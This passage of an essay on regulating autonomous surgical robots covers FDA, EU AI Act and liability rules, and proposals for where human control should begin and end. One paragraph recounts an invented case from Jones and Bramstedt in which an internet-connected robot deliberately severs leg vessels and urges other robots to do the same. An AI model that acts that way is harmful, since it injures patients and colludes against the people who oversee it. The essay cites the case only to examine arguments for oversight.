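Part of the licensing idea has since reappeared in an August 2026 FDA discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency is considering a competence test modelled on how doctors are trained and credentialed. A device would first undergo a broad assessment of its knowledge and safety, and the company would then have to confirm the device's performance in clinical conditions. The risk would depend on how independently the device acts and how serious an error would be. A robot that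 cuts near an artery without waiting for approval would rank near the top on both.

The paper isn't specifically about surgical robots, and it doesn't commit the FDA to anything. According to a second legal commentary, Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026), this approach would almost certainly require Congress to change the law.

Giving robots the same examinations as doctors also has a weakness. Examiners can't show a trainee surgeon every variation of the bile duct, but a trainee who handles the common ones well will usually notice when something looks strange. A robot with a learned policy might pass the same examination and then treat an unusual duct as an ordinary one. A robot's examination would therefore need to include many more unusual cases than a person's.

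### The European Union

Three European laws apply to autonomous robots in medicine. The Medical Device Regulation determines whether a robot can be sold, the AI Act adds requirements for artificial intelligence, and the Product Liability Directive governs claims against manufacturers.

The Medical Device Regulation sorts devices by risk into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, and independent certification organisations called notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk ones. The Regulation has no scale of autonomy, but one rule places a powered treatment device in Class III if it has a built-in diagnostic function that significantly determines how it treats the patient. The rule's examples are closed-loop systems, which adjust treatment to their own measurements, and automated external defibrillators. A robot that identified the bile duct and then decided where to clip could arguably fall under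 this rule, but a mill that follows an approved plan probably would not.

The AI Act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to act, which clearly includes a learned policy. It doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people, so some bone mills may fall outside it. AI generally counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a device that needs a notified body's assessment, or is itself such a device.

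Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override it;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts "in a safe state".

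Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a surgeon to approve each cut. Its last requirement, that a person be able to halt the system in a safe state, could be the hardest for a surgical robot to meet, because there may be no safe state halfway through a bowel join. The Article also doesn't set a minimum time for a person to react, so a manufacturer could provide a working stop button that nobody could press in time to stop a fast blade.

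These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. They were due to take effect in August 2027, but an amending law postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reported that this law entered into force in July 2026. The European Commission has also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most of the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, would not apply to them directly.

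The new Product Liability Directive will probably make more difference to an injured patient. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly counts software as a product. The patient still has to show a defect, an injury and a link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Several of its provisions would help the man with the severed artery:

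- If his claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's recordings.
- If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume a defect or a causal link, provided he shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to prove otherwise.
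- In judging whether the robot was defective, the court takes account of its ability to go on learning after it was sold.
- The manufacturer can remain liable for defects caused by its own software updates, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

In most member states, the manufacturer can still defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This defence could matter for a learned policy that fails only in patients with rare anatomy. A court would have to decide whether a defect was discoverable if finding it would have required a far larger trial than anyone had ever run.

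Each country's own law still governs claims against the surgeon and the hospital. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. A European patient may therefore find it easier to sue the manufacturer than the surgeon. That is sensible when the error came from the robot's control policy, because only the manufacturer can correct it in every hospital that uses the robot.

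## Where should the line between acceptable and unacceptable autonomy be drawn?

American and European regulators have not limited how autonomous a surgical robot can be, so surgeons, engineers and ethicists have proposed their own limits, most of which start from a single concern. Haltaufderheide and colleagues found that writers on robotic surgery generally want it to avoid harm, serve the patient's interests and leave humans in control, but that most discuss only one of these aims. This leaves unclear what to do when the aims conflict, for instance when a patient would die if the robot waited for a human.

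### A maximum level of autonomy

The simplest rule is to pick a level on an autonomy scale and forbid everything above it. *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (2026) adopts such a limit as a design aim. It describes a robotic assistant for Levels 2 and 3 and states that the goal is not to move towards Levels 4 and 5.

Regulators could apply a cap before a machine had hurt anyone, and patients could understand it. It would also limit predicate creep.

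However, experts disagree about which level each machine belongs to. Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*, put ROBODOC at Level 2, whereas Lee and colleagues put its successor at Level 3 and Gumbs and colleagues put bone mills at Level 4. A cap at Level 3 would therefore allow robotic knee milling under the first two classifications but forbid it under the third. On Gumbs's scale, the cap would also forbid laser eye surgery and radiation machines that destroy brain tumours. Raising it to Level 4 would still exclude pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. Gumbs and colleagues conclude that the task is to decide openly where each technology belongs and how to validate it, rather than to prohibit autonomy.

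A single agreed scale would remove the inconsistency, but an autonomy level still wouldn't measure what the patient stands to lose. Aurélien Guéroult, a trainee vascular surgeon, writes in Engelsberg Ideas' *Surgery and the limits of the robotic ideal* that machines can already take blood by themselves about as accurately as people. Such a machine might rank above a bone mill on some scales, even though its worst likely mistake is a bruise.

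### Control that varies with the machine and the tissue

*Meaningful human control* requires a human to understand, direct and be able to stop a machine well enough to be held responsible for what it does. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the idea in 2013 for autonomous weapons. It pointed out that a human in the loop who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information, does not meaningfully control the weapon.

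*Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems* (Battaglia, 2026) summarises two later attempts to define what control requires. Amoroso and Tamburrini gave the human three jobs: stepping in when a weapon malfunctions, making it clear who is responsible, and ensuring that machines don't make decisions about people's lives, bodies and property. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argued that being able to affect what a system does is not enough without the right knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A surgeon who cannot see the bile duct may have a working stop button, but she lacks the knowledge to use it well.

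Ficuciello and Tamburrini's group worked out what this means for surgery, using the levels in Yang's scale.

At Level 0, the robot filters out tremor and scales down the surgeon's movements, but only to make the instrument move more as she intends. She has control by design, because she can see whether the instrument did what she meant and correct it if it didn't.

A Level 1 robot can work against the surgeon's intentions. It may push the instrument along a set path or resist when she moves towards a forbidden region. Engineers call these software limits *virtual fixtures*. The surgeon must be able to overrule them, with enough time and information to judge whether she should. If a program learned where to put the forbidden region, she has to check it more often than one she drew herself, because the program's statistical model may be wrong.

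At Level 2, the surgeon chooses a task and the robot performs it while she watches with her hands free. How closely she has to watch depends on the tissue. ROBODOC can measure the position of bone precisely. STAR, which sewed pig bowel, works on tissue that moves with breathing and blood flow, so its supervisor has to check more often and judge whether the robot has adapted correctly to each unexpected change.

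At Level 3, the robot proposes strategies, and the surgeon chooses one or approves the robot's choice. To control the robot, she has to understand the reasons for each strategy, compare the strategies and decide in time. Ficuciello and colleagues suggest that robots may need to explain their proposals. They expect explanations to become more important if robots start to learn from the results of other robots' strategies instead of from surgeons.

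They consider Levels 4 and 5 too remote to analyse, but add a level between 3 and 4 called *restricted unconditional autonomy*. A robot at this level could plan and carry out a limited emergency task without a surgeon being able to approve or veto it. Their example is severe bleeding from an aneurysm (a weak bulge in an artery), where a robot working inside the blood vessels might stabilise the patient faster than a person could. They also mention a milder version, in which the robot acts by default and the surgeon has a brief chance to stop it. No robot had this kind of autonomy when they wrote.

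Grading control in this way puts the surgeon's attention where the machine is most likely to go wrong. According to the *Final Report for the Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (2026), participants expected adoption to follow a similar order. Autonomy would come first in predictable procedures, such as orthopaedic surgery and needle guidance, and humans would go on leading complex soft-tissue surgery for the foreseeable future.

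But the type of tissue can be a misleading guide. In the randomised hip trial, ROBODOC milled bone accurately, and the injuries were to a tendon beside it. A supervisor who relaxed because bone is rigid would have misjudged the risk. Robots that cut bone also don't have to follow a fixed plan. *ArthroCut* (2026) describes a learned policy for cutting the bones of the knee that can adapt its movements during the operation, so its supervisor would have more to check than ROBODOC's.

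A more serious difficulty, which Ficuciello and colleagues raise themselves, is that supervising a robot may require the expertise it is supposed to replace. Few surgeons can sew together blood vessels a millimetre or so wide. A robot that did it could let less experienced surgeons offer the operation, but they might not notice its mistakes. If only experts can supervise it safely, the robot won't make the operation available to many more patients. Ficuciello and colleagues ask whether special training could solve this, but nobody seems to have tested it.

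### A surgeon always in the loop

Other writers want a surgeon involved regardless of the machine or the tissue. Jones and Bramstedt (2026), in *The Bot is Up!*, propose the HOT-Bot framework (humane, oversight, transparency). Humane means that developers have designed the robot to be safe, fair and beneficial. Oversight means that the surgeon can override or stop the robot at any time and remains ultimately accountable for the operation. Transparency means telling surgeons and patients what the AI does and where its limits are. The framework rests on the precautionary principle, or "better safe than sorry", and would rule out fully autonomous surgery "for now".

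Jones, a children's surgeon, and Bramstedt, a bioethicist employed by the drug company Roche, illustrate the danger of autonomous surgery with two invented cases. In the first, a robot operating with the surgeon out of the loop misses a treatable cancer next to the tissue it is working on. Six months later the patient has symptoms and the tumour is much larger. In the second, a robot connected to the internet deliberately cuts the main artery and vein to the leg during a hernia repair and encourages other robots to do the same, putting more than 50,000 patients at risk.

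The first case is not a strong argument for the framework, because a surgeon watching the same video might have missed the cancer too. Malice in the second case is far-fetched, but one bad update could give every copy of a program the same fault, leaving the surgeon at each table as the patient's last protection.

The framework does not specify what evidence would bring "for now" to an end, and it gives little weight to the harm that precaution can cause. *SutureBot* (2025), which describes a robot that sews by itself, cites an estimate that 67 per cent of the world's population lacks access to surgical care and a forecast that the United States will be short of 10,100 to 19,900 surgical specialists by 2036. Robots could relieve such shortages only if each surgeon could look after more patients than she can operate on herself, which is impossible if she has to stand beside every robot throughout.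 And Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues argue that surgeons will have to do more overseeing as robots perform more of the operation.

However, a shortage of surgeons does not justify using a bad robot. The robot in *SutureBot* performs well below expert surgeons, and the paper warns against using such machines on patients too soon.

### Measured results alone

Someone who cares only about results would ask whether patients do better with the machine than without it. *Will your next surgeon be a robot?* (2025), a review of autonomy in robotic surgery, begins by noting that a patient's result depends on whether a surgeon is available, how skilled she is and how well she performs that day. If a machine could remove some of that variation and injure fewer people, a patient injured by a surgeon could reasonably ask why the hospital hadn't used the machine.

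This standard has a weak form, in which a hospital *may* use a safer machine, and a strong form, in which it *must*. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has defended something like the strong form in war. According to Battaglia, he argues that autonomous weapons could spare soldiers and civilians, don't get tired or upset, and might follow the laws of war more reliably, so not using them could be unethical.

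People disagree about how much safer than a human surgeon the machine has to be. Guéroult writes in Engelsberg Ideas that a robot surgeon's rate of errors or complications would have to be "far lower" than a human's. But waiting for a large improvement can harm patients. Suppose surgeons injure the bile duct in 0.3 per cent of gall-bladder removals and a robot would do so in 0.2 per cent. With 700,000 operations a year, as in the United States, holding the robot back until it reached 0.1 per cent would lead to 700 avoidable injuries every year. Requiring a margin makes sense while the robot's true injury rate is uncertain, or to allow for faults that all its copies share. Once researchers have measured the rate well, it is hard to justify holding back a robot that is safer than a surgeon.

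The fair comparison is between the robot and the care that the particular patient would otherwise get. A robot with a complication rate of 4 per cent would be a poor substitute for an expert whose rate is 2 per cent, but better than a surgeon who rarely performs the operation and whose rate is 8 per cent.

Results alone can't fully settle where to draw the line, because patients weigh pain, movement, survival and appearance differently. A robot with the best average results could still give a particular patient the result she least wanted.

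### Leaving trade-offs to people

That problem suggests dividing the work by type of decision. A machine may carry out an aim that a person has set, but it may not choose between a patient's conflicting interests.

No published rule appears to use exactly these words, but several come close. A gynaecologist interviewed for *Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot* said that a robot should never make critical clinical decisions without a physician's approval. In *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery*, the surgeon chooses the task and the robot chooses only among small movements, within safety limits approved beforehand. The European Parliament (2017) called for "supervised autonomy", in which a human surgeon always does the initial planning and makes the final decision to carry out the treatment. But this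 rule covers only what happens before the operation, so a surgeon could plan it, give the order to start and leave every later choice to the machine.

A salivary-gland tumour that surrounds the facial nerve is a good test of where to draw the line. Suppose the surgeon expected to spare the nerve, but during the operation the robot detects that the tumour surrounds it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the cancer comes back in 10 per cent of patients if the surgeon cuts the nerve to remove all of it, and in 25 per cent if the surgeon spares the nerve. Let *w* be how bad this patient thinks it would be to lose movement in half her face, on a scale where a recurrence counts as 1. If the two harms simply add up, the expected harm is 0.10 + *w* from cutting the nerve and 0.25 from sparing it, so cutting is better only if *w* is less than 0.15.

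A trumpeter, who needs both sides of her mouth, might put *w* at 0.5, while someone who dreads cancer above everything else might put it at 0.05. With the same scan and the same percentages, these two patients should then have opposite operations. A program trained on data from thousands of patients might estimate the 10 and 25 per cent better than any surgeon could, but it can't determine *w* by examining tissue, because *w* depends on what the patient values.

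If the surgeon asked beforehand and the patient said she wants to keep the nerve unless her life depends on losing it, that preference becomes part of the robot's aim, and the robot can spare the nerve without weighing one outcome against another. If nobody asked, the robot should stop and the surgeon should decide, using what she knows about the patient. If she doesn't know enough, she can spare the nerve, close the wound and ask. The patient can still choose to lose the nerve in a second operation, which has its own risks, but nobody can reliably restore a nerve once it has been cut.

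Jones and Bramstedt discuss a similar problem, in which a robot notices an unexpected cancer and could remove it, alert the surgeon or ignore it. They recommend that a robot tell the surgeon when it is uncertain what to do. Uncertainty is the wrong trigger for trade-offs, because the robot may have identified both the tumour and the nerve with 99 per cent confidence and still have no basis for choosing between them. A hard rule, like the one Anderson and Waxman suggest for weapons, would suit this case better. The robot would stop whenever completing the task meant cutting a structure on a list that the surgeon and patient had agreed on.

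This line is hard to apply because people can build a trade-off into a technical setting without noticing. A surgeon who removes a kidney tumour also takes a rim of healthy tissue around it. A wider rim makes it less likely that any cancer is left, but it leaves the patient with less kidney. Whoever sets a robot's margin to 5 millimetres instead of 2 is making that trade-off. The right setting also depends on the purpose of the operation. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) mentions robots that clear tumours from blocked airways to relieve symptoms, where leaving part of the tumour behind is acceptable, though it would be a failure in an operation meant to cure the patient.

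A robot that stopped for every trade-off of this kind would never finish an operation. The line is workable only if surgeons set the important margins in advance and the robot stops for choices that a patient would want to know about. Surgeons already have to identify those choices when they decide what to discuss with a patient before surgery.

### The same six acts under each rule

None of these works applied its rule to all six acts below, so the verdicts are inferred from what each rule requires. The cap is Level 3 on Yang's scale, the highest level at which a human still selects or approves the strategy.

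| Act | Cap at Level 3 | Graded control | Surgeon always in the loop | Results alone | Line by type of decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser reshaping of the cornea | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the benefit outweighs the side effects | Allowed |
| Milling a knee to an approved plan | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, but not required | Allowed |
| Learned gall-bladder removal with a surgeon present | Single steps only | Allowed if she can catch errors in time | Allowed if she can override it | Not yet, except in trials | Allowed if it stops for trade-offs |
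| Stopping a haemorrhage where no surgeon can be reached | Forbidden | Possibly, as an exception | Forbidden | Allowed if better than waiting | Allowed |
| Operating on a competent person who refuses | No answer | Forbidden, because she has not consented | Forbidden | Allowed if it would improve her health | Forbidden |
| An autonomous weapon firing at a person | Forbidden, by analogy | Forbidden | Forbidden, by analogy | Allowed if it reduces wrongful deaths | Forbidden |

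All the rules allow the laser and the mill, although nobody can put back the cornea or bone these machines remove. So letting a machine do something irreversible can't always be wrong. In both cases, a surgeon decides what to remove before the machine starts. Irreversibility matters more when the machine chooses the cut itself, because then nobody has reviewed it.

For robotic gall bladder surgery, the results standard is the strictest, although it sounds the most favourable to machines. Learned policies have no results in patients yet, so under this standard their routine use isn't justified. The rule that a surgeon must always be in the loop is more permissive. A hospital that relied on it alone could start using a robot before anyone knew how often it injured patients, as long as the surgeon could override it. Graded control is stricter than this rule because it also requires that the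 surgeon be able to recognise the wrong duct and stop the robot before it cuts.

The rules disagree most about medicine in the case of a haemorrhage, because time is short and there may be no alternative to the robot. An adult has about five litres of blood, and losing two can be fatal. A patient bleeding at 200 millilitres a minute loses that much in ten minutes. If a surgeon is in the room and needs 30 seconds to approve the robot's plan, the patient loses another 100 millilitres, which is usually acceptable for the sake of a second opinion. If the nearest surgeon is two hours away, insisting on her approval means letting the patient die.

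Ficuciello and colleagues defended their exception by arguing that a robot might be faster than the surgeon. For most bleeding, a better reason is that no surgeon is present. Bleeding inside the skull may be different, because a small amount of blood can do damage quickly, so even a short delay may matter.

Drawing the line by type of decision allows the robot to act because survival nearly always outweighs an unconscious, bleeding patient's other interests. If the robot could save her only by cutting off the blood supply to her leg, those interests would conflict. Unless she was known to have refused, it should probably still act, since most people would rather lose a leg than die.

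An exception for cases where no surgeon is available needs a limit, or hospitals could use it to justify employing fewer surgeons. It should apply where nobody could reasonably have provided a surgeon, as on a ship at sea, but not where a hospital has left its night shift unstaffed. Ficuciello and colleagues also doubt that fully autonomous robots would do much for poor or remote areas. They think the machines might be so expensive that only the rich could use them, along with people who have no other option, such as astronauts or soldiers wounded in enemy territory.

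**If a patient refuses an operation**, a cap on autonomy doesn't protect her, because it regulates the machine and not her permission. A surgeon who operated on her anyway with an ordinary scalpel would comply with the cap. The results standard would allow the operation if it improved her health, even though operating on someone who has refused is a serious wrong. Its defenders could count respect for her choice as one of the results, but then they would no longer be relying on measured outcomes alone. If the line is drawn by type of decision, neither a machine nor a surgeon has anything left to decide, because the patient has already weighed her own interests.

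Only the results standard could permit an autonomous weapon. Battaglia rejects Arkin's argument because she thinks responsibility depends on people being able to demand reasons from each other and answer for what they did, which a machine can't do. A surgical robot can't do this either, but a surgeon can still answer to the patient for the decision to operate, whereas nobody can answer for an autonomous weapon's choice of target. Fewer deaths on average wouldn't change that, though they might still matter a great deal to the civilians who survived.

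### Using the rules together

The rules conflict less if each is used where it works best. Consent comes first, because no safety record makes up for the lack of it when the patient is able to decide. The type of decision then determines whether a human has to make it, either beforehand or during a pause. Graded control determines how closely the surgeon has to watch the rest, and results determine whether the hospital should be using the machine at all.

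The cap and the requirement that a surgeon always stay in the loop are therefore useful as temporary rules for machines with a short record, because regulators can enforce them without waiting for a large trial. A gall-bladder robot that uses machine learning should start with a surgeon beside it who approves each irreversible step. If its results in patients are good, she could let it make routine cuts without her approval, but it should still stop for her when it finds a tumour around a nerve.
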